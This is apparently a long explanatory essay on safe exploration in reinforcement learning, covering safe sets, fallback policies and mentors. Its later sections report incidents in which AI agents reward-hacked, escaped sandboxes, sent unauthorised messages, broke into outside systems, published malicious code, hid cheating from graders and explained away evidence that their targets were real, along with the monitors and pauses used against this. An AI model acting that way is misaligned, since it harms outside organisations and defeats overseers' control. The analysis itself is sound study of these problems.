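The explorer with no requirement learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. An explorer that used the averaged model did just as badly, even with the requirement set at 98 percent. So when mistakes are permanent, a safety requirement can help an agent learn more, although in this test a stricter requirement still reduced how much the agent learned. No policy could meet a requirement of 100 percent.

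A route with a way back can still pass through unsafe places. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) tested both conditions, safe terrain and a way back, on a smaller piece of simulated Mars, 120 by 70 metres. An explorer that avoided unsafe terrain but ignored the way back quickly reached a spot with no safe path to its next target. An explorer that checked only for a way back ruled nothing out, because every place counted as reachable. With both conditions, the method explored more than 80 percent of the area it could safely reach.

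### Why safe exploration needs prior knowledge

An agent can learn that an action is dangerous by trying it, by generalising from similar cases or by being told. If it has no similar cases and nobody tells it, it can only find out by trying the action, so no algorithm can guarantee that its exploration will be safe.

The "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) reduces this argument to two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't tell which is which until it has tried one, and it can't undo that choice.

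The claim that there are only three ways to learn of a danger is nearly true by definition if "being told" is read broadly enough. That phrase has to include an engineer's rule, a simulator, a record of somebody else's accident, a policy known to be safe and a supervisor's demonstration.

The first trial is a gamble, but that doesn't always matter. If a person can put the cart back after every bump, and the bumps do little damage, the cart can learn from them. Plaut and colleagues count recoverable errors as one of three ways around the problem, along with prior knowledge and outside help. A careful agent can also stop partway through a trial. For example, a cart can creep forward and brake when its wheels begin to slip. This works only if danger builds up gradually, which is again an assumption about similar cases, and it fails at a stairwell, where the wheels don't slip before the cart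 reaches the edge.

Generalisation also requires prior knowledge about which cases count as similar. An agent that has only been to safe places can't check whether its idea of similarity holds in dangerous ones.

Even when an agent can ask a person for help, relying on similarity between situations may not be enough to keep it safe. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that faces a long series of situations, each with some chance of catastrophe, and can ask a mentor what to do. The agent's overall chance of survival is the product of its chances at each step, so at 99.9 percent per step, it has only a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 steps. They assume that copying the mentor's action from a similar situation lowers the chance of survival by at most L times the distance between the two situations. They prove that,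 even with this assumption, in the worst case an agent either keeps asking constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, although the mentor never would. The agent can safely ask less and less often if the mentor's behaviour follows a rule from a sufficiently simple class and the agent knows that class beforehand.

The argument therefore holds with one amendment. Safe exploration requires prior knowledge or help, unless mistakes are cheap and reversible.

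### How a known safe set grows

Most methods with guarantees start from a small set of states or policies that are known to be safe, and then enlarge it. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, give a simple form of the rule. Each state s has an unknown safety score, which must be at least h. A known number L, called a Lipschitz constant, limits how much the score can change per unit of distance. The agent adds s to its safe set if some state s′ already in the set satisfies

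(lowest plausible score at s′) − L × (distance from s′ to s) ≥ h

The agent must also be able to reach s from the safe set and get back again through states that pass the same test.

Suppose the cart faces an unknown row of ten floor cells, some of them slippery. Its sensors measure wheel slip, and it can brake reliably as long as the slip is at most 20 percent. High slip is bad, so the signs in the rule change, and a new cell passes if

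(highest plausible slip at s′) + L × (distance from s′ to s) ≤ 20

The designer assumes that neighbouring cells differ by at most 4 points and that each reading is within 1 point of the truth. The true values, which the cart doesn't know, are 5, 6, 8, 11, 14, 17, 21, 22, 18 and 14 percent. A person has declared cell 1 safe, and the cart's readings happen to be exact.

| Where the cart measures | Reading | Highest plausible slip there | New cells that pass | Nearest cell that fails |
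|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 5% | 6% | 2, 3 and 4 (at most 10, 14 and 18%) | 5 (up to 22%) |
| Cell 4 | 11% | 12% | 5 and 6 (at most 16 and 20%) | 7 (up to 24%) |
| Cell 6 | 17% | 18% | None | 7 (up to 22%) |

The cart reached cell 6 without risking a slip of more than 20 percent, but it had to go to the edge of the safe set to get there. If it had stayed in cell 1 and measured the slip there perfectly, cell 5 could still have had a slip of 5 + 4 × 4 = 21 percent, so the cart would never have entered it. The method of Murali and colleagues therefore sends the agent to the state with the most uncertain safety score among those from which the safe set might grow.

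If there were a drop between cells 5 and 6 that the cart couldn't climb back up, cell 6 would fail even though its slip was acceptable, unless another route back were known to be safe.

### Optimism about reward, pessimism about harm

A robot with many continuous measurements can't list every state as a floor cell, so ActSafe grows a set of safe policies instead. It uses a learned world model that gives a prediction and a margin of error. Any version of the world that fits within those margins counts as plausible. ActSafe evaluates each policy's harm under the worst plausible version, and the reward or information the policy might bring under the best one.

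Suppose the collision budget is 0.02 per run and the cart's model gives these ranges:

| Route | Plausible return | Plausible collisions per run |
|---|---|---|
| Main aisle | 8 to 9 | 0 to 0.01 |
| Side aisle | 6 to 12 | 0.005 to 0.018 |
| Loading bay | 9 to 14 | 0 to 0.03 |

A planner that used the middle of each range would take the loading bay, which might exceed the budget. A planner that was pessimistic about everything would take the main aisle on every run and learn little. A planner that was pessimistic about collisions but optimistic about the return would rule out only the loading bay and choose the side aisle. Driving there narrows the ranges for the side aisle, and may narrow those for the loading bay if the two are similar. The uncertainty penalties used in offline planning would discourage the cart from exploring the side aisle.

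ActSafe works in two stages. For a fixed number of episodes it ignores the reward and looks for the most informative safe policy:

maximize the expected model uncertainty along the run, subject to max J_c(π, f) ≤ d

The maximum is over all plausible models f, and J_c is the expected cost of policy π. In the second stage, the method maximizes reward under the same limit.

As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy tried in training stays within the budget, and that after a finite number of episodes the result is nearly as good as the best policy reachable by expanding the safe set. The proof requires at least one policy known to be safe at the start, smooth dynamics and costs, normally distributed random disturbances, and correct margins of error. As and colleagues obtain such margins by assuming a limit on how complicated the true dynamics are and using a Gaussian process,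 a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data.

In two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, ActSafe with a Gaussian process never violated the safety limits during ten episodes of exploration. A version without pessimism violated them but reached a higher reward. For robots that see through a camera, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks. The networks start untrained, so the agent first had 200,000 steps of practice in which safety didn't count. After that, it violated the limits much less than earlier methods did.

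### A fallback policy

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, remove the separate exploration stage. Their method, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy from a simulator or from recordings, and keeps it as a fallback while a new policy learns. Before each action, SOOPER computes

(cost so far) + γᵗ × (pessimistic later cost if the agent takes this action and then follows the fallback)

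If the total is below the budget d, the agent takes the new policy's action, and otherwise it switches to the fallback. This works for much the same reason as the requirement to be able to return. After any action the rule allows, the agent can still switch to the fallback and expect to stay within the budget.

For example, suppose the new policy selects a turn into the side aisle. With no collisions so far and no discounting, the model predicts 0.006 collisions if the cart turns and then follows the fallback. Adding 0.017 for the model's uncertainty brings the total to 0.023, which exceeds the budget of 0.02, so the cart stays on the cautious route. After more runs nearby, the allowance for uncertainty might fall to 0.009. The total would then be 0.015, and the cart could turn.

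The new policy trains inside the world model, where an imagined run ends as soon as the fallback would take over. The policy then receives the lowest plausible return that the fallback would earn from that point, so it learns to avoid triggering the fallback wherever it can safely do better. A bonus for visiting uncertain places encourages it to collect the data needed to relax the rule.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER keeps the expected cost of every episode within the budget. They also prove a bound on total regret, the reward lost over all episodes compared with the best safe policy. Regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode goes to zero. ActSafe has no such bound and may earn very little reward while it explores. The assumptions are similar to ActSafe's, except that SOOPER needs a fallback policy that is safe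 under every model the agent considers plausible at the start. From every state, the fallback must also cause no more expected cost than the best safe policy.

In five simulated tasks, SOOPER started with policies from a simulator whose physics differed from the test's. It stayed within the cost limit in all five and did about as well as, or better than, every other method that also stayed within the limit. Wendl and colleagues then trained it on a real remote-controlled race car, which received 60 commands a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five training runs, the reward roughly doubled from the starting policy's, and the measured cost stayed within the limit throughout.

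*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, treats the allowance for uncertainty as too cautious. Its method draws complete candidate models at random and requires a policy to meet the cost limit in every one. In the pendulum and pole tasks, the method stayed within the limit, while a version that checked only the average model exceeded it in both. On the race car, over three training runs, the method again improved the reward and stayed within the limit, while checking only the average model led to higher costs.

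The race-car results are encouraging, but the proofs don't fully cover them. For the car, both teams used ensembles of neural networks, whose margins of error may be wrong. Both methods also limit only the expected cost of a run, and assume that someone returns the robot to a starting position after each run.

### Staying within known behaviour, and cheaper computation

A designer can avoid having to expand a safe set by never leaving it. In *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) collect all their data with a behaviour policy that they assume never enters an unsafe state. This policy needs to vary its actions but doesn't need to be good at the task. The method uses these data to learn Q(s, a), an estimate of the return after taking action a in state s. The final policy favours actions with a high Q, but a penalty keeps it close to the behaviour policy. The same kind of penalty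 kept Dreamer 4 close to human players.

If human drivers used only cells 1 to 4 of the slippery row, the cart could learn the best way to use those four cells, but it would have no data on cells 5 and 6.

Lim and colleagues tested the method on two small standard problems. In FrozenLake, where an agent crosses a 16-square grid with holes in the ice, the method learned faster and more steadily than ordinary Q-learning from the same behaviour policy. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole, it generally tilted the pole less than other methods with similar returns. But it was too cautious and performed poorly when the actions were continuous and it had to estimate the behaviour policy from recordings.

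The final policy is less certain to be safe than the training. The method gives every action a small probability, including actions the behaviour policy never takes. In FrozenLake, untried actions keep their starting value of zero, which does no harm because no reward is negative. In a task where every action loses points, zero would be better than anything the agent had experienced, so the final policy could favour untried actions.

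Murali and colleagues keep the growing safe set but reduce the computation. The time to update a standard Gaussian process rises with the cube of the number of readings, so ten times as many readings take about 1,000 times as long. Their method instead averages nearby readings and stores running totals for each cell. A new reading changes only the totals of nearby cells, so each update takes about the same time however much data the agent has.

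They compared the two approaches on real terrain data from Mars, in a grid of 40 by 40 cells. Slopes steeper than 29 degrees, about a sixth of the grid, counted as unsafe. Exploration took 0.79 seconds of computing time with the new method, compared with 10.73 seconds for a method based on Gaussian processes. The Gaussian-process method entered unsafe terrain once and the new one never did, though a single violation is weak evidence about which is safer. Averaging uses the readings less efficiently, so the agent needs more of them. The new method may therefore suit a rover with a weak computer better than a cart that has to drive past workers for every reading.

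The two methods also need different prior knowledge. Lim and colleagues' method must be given a policy that is safe everywhere it goes. Murali and colleagues' method needs only a safe starting area, but it requires knowing the Lipschitz constant and what each action does.

### Asking a mentor

An agent can also hand a decision to someone who knows better. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealized agent that weighs many theories of its world, as the test of Bengio and colleagues does. It keeps the most probable theories until together they account for more than a fraction β of its belief. It then picks the policy with the best worst case among them:

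maximize over policies [ minimum over the kept theories of the expected return ]

Before each action, the agent decides whether to defer to a mentor. It randomly picks a theory of the world and a theory of how the mentor behaves, according to their probabilities, and uses them to calculate the reward the mentor would get. It defers if that reward exceeds its own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case reward is zero whatever it does.

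With β close enough to 1, this agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before, even if nobody has described the event to it. To see why, take any such event E, such as the cart knocking over a shelf. One theory matches the real world exactly until E happens, and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. As long as E has not happened, the data can't distinguish this theory from the truth. If the agent keeps it, any plan that causes E has a worst case of zero, so the agent chooses something else or asks the mentor. If w is the initial probability of this theory, then

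P(the agent is never the first to cause E) ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/w

If w is 0.001, a guarantee of 99 percent requires β = 0.99999. The agent then has to take very improbable theories seriously.

Such an agent can still improve on its mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads earns twice as much. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that its chance of deferring to the mentor falls to zero.

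These results depend on the true theory being among those the agent considers, and they don't establish how long learning takes. The calculations they require are also impossible in any realistic setting. The cart is only as safe as the mentor it asks, because the mentor may cause the event.

A 2025 algorithm by Plaut and colleagues uses a measure of distance between situations instead of the long list of theories. The agent mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm and asks a mentor for help when its situation is unlike any it has asked about before. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the mentor's behaviour follows a simple enough rule, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while its questions become rare, even with unlimited possible states, irreversible mistakes and no resets.

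### Where the guarantees fail

**Wrong smoothness assumptions.** Suppose someone spills oil in cell 4, raising its slip to 30 percent while cells 3 and 5 stay the same. From its reading in cell 1, the cart still calculates that cell 4's slip is at most 18 percent, so it drives into the oil. If the designer allows for spills by letting neighbouring cells differ by 25 points, cell 2 could have a slip of 31 percent, so the cart never leaves cell 1. A smaller mistake can also do harm. If the designer had set the limit at 2 points per cell, the cart would have calculated from the same reading that cell 7's slip was at most 18 percent, when it is actually 21. Readings in cells 4 and 6 wouldn't have revealed the mistake, because readings of 5, 11 and 17 percent in cells 1, 4 and 6 fit a limit of 2 points per cell if each can be off by 1 point.

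**Poorly calibrated uncertainty** has a similar effect. If the slip sensor always reads 2 points too low, it shows 15 percent for cell 6, and the cart calculates that slip in cell 7 is at most 20 percent and drives into it. Taking more readings reduces the cart's estimated uncertainty without correcting the error. An ensemble of neural networks can fail in the same way, as probably happened in the Wall task.

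**Large state spaces** make the guarantees expensive. The row of cells has one dimension. If the danger depended on ten quantities, such as speed, load and tyre wear, and each had 20 levels, there would be about 10 trillion cells. Similarity between cells helps less as dimensions increase. In the bound that Plaut and colleagues prove for n dimensions, the average loss per step shrinks with the number of steps T roughly as

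T^(−1/(2n + 2))

To halve it, an agent needs 16 times as many steps in one dimension and about 4 million times as many in ten. Sampling candidate models also scales badly, because the number of models required by Vignola and colleagues' proof can grow exponentially with the number of quantities in the state. They found that far fewer models were enough in practice, but the proof doesn't apply when fewer are used.

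**Excessive caution** keeps an agent from finding good policies. In the slippery row, cells 9 and 10 are safe, but the cart never reaches them because cells 7 and 8 are in the way. Vignola and colleagues point out that the set of safe policies may likewise consist of separate regions, and their guarantee covers only policies that the agent can reach from its starting policies through small safe changes. A much better policy may exist in another region. The safety margins can also rule out safe options within reach. If cell 7 had a slip of 19 percent, it would be safe, but the cart would still stay out because the cell's bound would be 22 percent.

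Outside knowledge can close such a gap, even though more exploration of the same kind can't. If a person carried the cart to cell 10 and declared that cell safe, a reading of 14 percent there would mean that cell 9 is at most 19 percent, and the cart could use both cells.

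## Exploration by language-model agents during training

The cart in the slippery row could use a reading in one cell to judge the next because slip changed gradually with distance. A language-model agent acts by writing commands and sending web requests, which have no natural measure of distance, so a record of safe commands is little help in judging a new one. A command that deletes a temporary folder may differ by one character from a command that deletes a customer's records, and the same command can be harmless on a test copy of a database but disastrous on the original.

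A designer can't list every possible harm either. The cart's cost counted collisions, but an agent with a command line and an internet connection can leak a password, spend money, mislead a person or overload somebody else's server. Some of these harms can't be undone. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that found a better way to train a small language model. OpenAI had told it to post its results only in a workplace chat, but it published them on a public website. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work. That leak happened to be useful, but people who had seen a leaked password could also still use it after the post was withdrawn.

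Developers therefore rely mostly on isolation. They run the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment with few or no outside connections, and let it try almost anything there. The developer thus supplies the whole safe set at the start. Mistakes inside it do little harm, because the developer can replace the sandbox if the agent wrecks it. This works only as long as the agent stays inside, and an agent that gets better at solving problems may also get better at finding a way out. According to OpenAI, its earlier models stopped when they met a restriction, while the newer model often kept trying.

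### How training can reward leaving the task

Suppose a training task is broken because a file it needs is missing. Every attempt that uses the intended method gets a reward of 0. In a few attempts, the agent tries something outside the task, such as looking for the answer key, and one of these attempts succeeds. The grader gives the correct answer a reward of 1, and training then makes the steps that led to it more likely, including the search for the key. This is reward hacking, and its reward advantage over the intended method is much larger when the task is broken.

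For example, suppose the intended means succeed on 80 percent of attempts at solvable tasks, out-of-scope means succeed on 50 percent of attempts at any task, and the agent can tell when an attempt has failed.

| Habit | Success on solvable tasks | Success on broken tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Intended means only | 80% | 0% |
| Out-of-scope means only | 50% | 50% |
| Intended means first, then out-of-scope means if they fail | 90% | 50% |

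If all the tasks are solvable, an agent that always cheats does worse than an honest one. But an agent that cheats only after failing does better than an honest one, by 10 percentage points on solvable tasks and 50 on broken ones. Fixing the broken tasks would therefore remove most but not all of the incentive to cheat.

OpenAI investigated whether something like this had happened in earlier training. The investigation followed an incident in July 2026, when models OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their isolated environment and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report gives examples from the earlier training. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original program. It gained access to the original, copied it exactly and received a reward. Another had to publish a post with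 a particular "last updated" time, but the page had no way to set the time. The agent explored the system until it could change the time, and was also rewarded.

OpenAI then reviewed the written reasoning from past training runs. Cheating had increased over the runs that contributed to the July incident, and in one of them, probing of the computer system beyond the task had also increased. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents had stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious ones, such as those sharing data, had risen sharply. OpenAI thinks agents began sending unauthorised messages by generalising from training with an official collaboration tool.

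The increases are consistent with the mechanism but don't prove it, because agents may also become more capable and persistent during training. OpenAI did the review in hindsight, and what counts as cheating isn't always clear, since developers sometimes want an agent to find a hidden shortcut.

In the security evaluation, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22 percent of the evaluation but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their unauthorised messages. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Some of the 198 may be possible but very hard. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to take part in the messaging when they had longer to work, so difficulty and time may both have contributed to it.

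Anthropic has tested the effect of training more directly, using a simplified simulation of the July attack with a task that couldn't be completed honestly. None of the eight ordinary Claude models it tested attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in environments that encourage reward hacking did so in 38 percent of runs. The simulation used intentionally simple weaknesses, so it measured willingness to attack, not skill.

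### When an agent explains away the evidence

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident among records that its first search had missed. In all four, the model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

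Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as part of a simulation. In September, it revised that view and said the models had shown biased reasoning, by interpreting evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and recklessness, by persisting with a task even when this could cause harm.

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious code in a public software repository. To find out whether the model could have recognised that its environment was real, Anthropic showed the results of its actions, one at a time, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be probable signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement in its reasoning for only 1 percent of the results. It described 72 percent as part of the simulation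 and did not address whether the rest were real.

Anthropic also restarted the run from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, and added stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in about 88 percent of runs, up from about 11 percent, but it still took out-of-scope actions about 45 percent of the time. Telling the model explicitly that the system was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the code by the original route, but in 22 percent of runs it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

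At one point Anthropic asked the model how likely it was that the target was real, and it answered 5 percent. When asked why it was continuing, it lowered its estimate to between 1 and 2 percent, or less. Such a change could alter the result of the cautious test of Bengio and colleagues, which keeps any theory that is probable enough and rejects a plan if a remaining theory predicts too much harm. With α at 0.017, a 5 percent chance that the target is real would block the attack, but a 1 percent chance would not. The test therefore can't protect anyone if the agent supplies the probabilities and adjusts them to suit its plan.

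The other models failed in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model concluded that it was using a replica of the entire internet. It stopped the attack when it realised its mistake, but continued in most reruns from that point.

In a later set of simulated exercises, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only when they had described their surroundings as simulated. The results are difficult to interpret because the surroundings were in fact simulated.

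### Faulty configuration or trained behaviour?

One view is that these were mainly security failures. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a post on the blog of the security company Sophos, McKerchar describes OpenAI's incident as more about containment than about an attacker, and sees the same lessons in Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) partly supports this view. It attributes the internet access in the first three incidents to an error in another company's test environment, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four.

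OpenAI also missed a chance to intervene. On June 27, a monitoring tool picked up suspicious activity, which staff traced to a security evaluation. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

OODA Loop's *What Happened* quotes the opposite view, that OpenAI's models shared ways to hack and cheat while still in training, "and were trained on that basis". On this view, a better sandbox would have hidden the problem without solving it.

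Both factors affect how many agents escape:

expected escapes = number of runs × chance that an agent looks for a way out × chance that it finds one

Suppose there are a million runs, the agent looks for a way out of the sandbox in one run in 100, and one search in 10,000 succeeds. The expected number of escapes is one. If training raises the search rate to one run in ten, the expected number is ten, even though the sandbox is no worse. A configuration error that leaves internet access open can have a much larger effect, because then almost any agent that looks for a way out will find one.

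The configuration view fits Anthropic's incidents better than OpenAI's. An error in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open in Anthropic's incidents, while OpenAI's agents got past working restrictions by finding previously unknown software flaws. There is also more evidence that training contributed at OpenAI, where out-of-scope behaviour was rewarded and became more common. Anthropic found biased reasoning in its training runs, but it didn't increase as training went on, and the company found no single cause. Anthropic did find that more alignment training reduced it, so training can affect this behaviour even if it didn't create it.

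Poor isolation explains how the harm reached other organisations, but not why Mythos 5 carried on when the evidence suggested that its targets were real, or why OpenAI's agents put so much effort into getting out.

### Changing the tasks and the reward

Making every task solvable would remove the strongest incentive in the example above. OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks but says the scale of its training makes it hard to catch them all. Anthropic has renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that reward misbehaviour, and believes this has already improved its newer models. But a task that no model has solved isn't necessarily broken, and a developer that deletes all such tasks may lose some that would teach or measure a new ability.

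Developers can also penalise out-of-scope means. OpenAI is adding reward models that look for unsafe behaviour throughout training. In the example, out-of-scope means succeed half the time, so their average reward on a broken task is 0.5. A detector that catches 40 percent of attempts and subtracts 1 for each lowers that average to 0.1. If it catches 60 percent, the average falls to -0.1, and training discourages those means. However, Farquhar and colleagues warn that an agent may learn to avoid the detector instead. OpenAI's models had already tried to hide cheating from automated graders by altering their outputs or message logs. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs its graders and monitors ultimately relied on.

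Clearer instructions are easy to add and may help a lot. In preliminary tests after the July incident, OpenAI gave its models the software setup from Codex, its coding product, along with the Codex instructions, which include staying within bounds. The models' tendency to break into systems outside the task fell to less than 1 percent of its previous level.

Instructions can lose their effect during a long run. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to use, the model stopped 90 percent of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40 percent of the time if it came three turns earlier.

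### Offline and simulated worlds

程 (2026), in the Chinese news report *OpenAI开始断网训练最强模型*, notes that removing all web tasks would make training too different from the work agents will later do on the web. OpenAI instead uses an offline world of stored pages that agents can search and browse. This keeps mistakes away from real websites, but stored pages go out of date and can't respond to everything an agent might do. A saved page from a shop, for example, can show a product but can't process an order.

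An offline copy of the web protects other people only if the agent can't reach the live internet. On September 20, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs was supposed to use a stored copy of the web but reached the live internet and contacted a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

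OpenAI now requires stronger isolation, with separate layers of protection intended to keep one failure from opening a route to the internet. If two layers each fail once in 1,000 attempts, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million attempts. But the second layer may add almost no protection if both depend on the same faulty service.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes how the company used its strongest models to attack its own defences. These agents escaped from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to contain untrusted programs), found new routes to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. It is much better to find such weaknesses in a planned test than in an incident, but others may remain.

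A language model can also simulate the environment an agent trains in. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025) introduced DreamGym, in which a language model reasons step by step about what each action would lead to, then produces the next state and the reward. The model draws on a store of past experience that starts with real recordings, and the system creates new tasks that challenge the current agent. In environments where ordinary reinforcement learning was possible but resource-intensive, agents trained only on simulated experience matched agents trained in the real environment. On WebArena, a set of web tasks poorly suited to ordinary reinforcement learning, DreamGym beat the other methods by more than 30 percent. Agents that practised in simulation first needed much less real experience.

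This kind of training keeps the agent's mistakes off real websites, but the agent may learn to exploit the simulator's errors. Suppose a simulated shop accepts any discount code that looks plausible. An agent rewarded for buying cheaply will learn to invent codes, which won't work in a real shop, and trying them there might count as attempted fraud. If the language model that simulates the shop also decides the reward, the agent may learn to write a confident message saying the purchase succeeded. Recordings from real websites can correct some of these errors, but only where the recordings cover what the agent tries.

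A simulation can also leave out the consequences that make an action harmful. If deleting a shared folder never inconveniences anyone in the simulation, an agent has no reason to avoid it. In its exercises, Anthropic found that details of a simulated environment can reveal that it is simulated, such as messages from supposed people that read as if a language model had written them. Its models seemed more willing to act harmfully when they concluded that they were in a simulation. An agent that practises mostly in simulations might learn to treat real websites as simulated too, but neither DreamGym's results nor Anthropic's exercises establish whether this happens.

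### Monitoring and pauses

Isolation can fail without anyone noticing, so developers also monitor what agents do. In the July incident, OpenAI detected suspicious activity six days after the break-in at Hugging Face had ended. OpenAI's newer monitors check the whole sequence of commands, because steps that are acceptable individually can together lead to a result that nobody would approve.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which small classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they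 can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the agents' own activity, although this varies widely. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* says that OpenAI doesn't plan to pass this cost directly to customers.

OpenAI estimates that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But an alert helps only if something then stops the agent. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the September breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours.

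Monitors that read an agent's reasoning can also repeat its mistakes. When Anthropic tested such monitors on its incidents, they missed the one involving Mythos 5 because they accepted the model's reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. Another set of monitors, built to block attempted sandbox escapes in real time, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

The most expensive response was to pause training. In the summer, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its systems. Its largest planned run was still on hold in August. OpenAI said the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI did so partly because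 of the Hugging Face incident and partly because it had concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, posed a critical cybersecurity risk.

Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the summer's improvements were insufficient. After the September 20 incident, OpenAI stopped the affected run and then all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. This second pause lasted 11 days, according to 程.

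During that pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document the evidence for safety before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI said that making safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power was a long-term aim, because new abilities can bring behaviour that is hard to predict. In October, it announced that training had resumed. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI had by then barred internet access when training its frontier models.

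## How competition between developers affects safety

When OpenAI paused its training in 2026, its rivals could continue theirs. A developer that expects to fall behind if it pauses may decide not to. For the same reason, it may decide not to use a safety method that makes its system weaker, slower to build or more expensive.

### The safety tax

In the warehouse, the safety tax for taking the long aisle instead of the shortcut was 2 points out of 10. A developer can likewise measure the tax as the performance a safer method loses for the same money and time, or as the extra time or money it needs to reach the same performance.

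| Safer method | What the developer gives up | An indication of the size |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter planning horizon | Success at distant goals | 30 percent success when looking five steps ahead, 47 percent when looking all the way to the goal (Alrasheed and colleagues) |
| Pessimism | Good plans that the data don't yet cover | Exploration without pessimism earned more reward but broke the safety limits (As and colleagues) |
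| Approval instead of outcomes | Strategies that the overseer can't recognise as good | Nobody has measured it on a large task |
| Isolation | Practice on live websites, and time to secure the sandbox | Two weeks without some of OpenAI's training |
| Monitoring | Computing power | About 20 percent on top of what OpenAI's agents use |

Some safety methods also improve performance. Zhang and colleagues trained a home robot that succeeded slightly more often with a limit on harm than without one, and the round-trip check nearly doubled a planner's success on the Wall task. A developer has reason to adopt such methods even if it cares only about performance.

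The tax also depends on who bears the loss from accidents. If the warehouse itself loses 50 points for each collision, the long aisle is better by 3 points. The warehouse does 2 points worse with the long aisle only if someone else, such as an injured worker, bears the loss.

### How rivals can end up with less safety than they want

The argument that competition erodes safety runs as follows:

1. Safer training costs performance or time.
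2. Developers gain from being ahead of their rivals.
3. No developer can make its rivals pay the same tax.
4. Each developer therefore uses less safety than all of them would prefer.

Suppose two warehouses compete for a contract worth 10. If they use the same route, they split the contract. If only one uses the shortcut, it delivers faster and wins the whole contract. A warehouse that uses the shortcut loses 3 to collisions. The table shows what one warehouse earns.

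| | Rival uses the long aisle | Rival uses the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the long aisle | 5 | 0 |
| Uses the shortcut | 7 | 2 |

The shortcut earns a warehouse more whatever its rival does, so both warehouses use it. They earn 2 each, although they would earn 5 each if both used the long aisle.

This result depends on the numbers, and each premise is open to objection. Reliability can attract customers, which weakens the first two premises. If enough customers disliked accidents, the safer warehouse might keep 40 percent of the contract. Against a careful rival, the shortcut would then earn 6 − 3 = 3, less than the 5 from sharing the contract. The long aisle would be better in every case. But customers can reward only the safety they can see. A business that rents an AI agent notices when the agent fails at a task, but it can't easily check how securely the developer trained it.

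*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a similar effect in hiring. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and he calls this a "Race to the Top". Amodei is an interested party, and he also accepts that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom.

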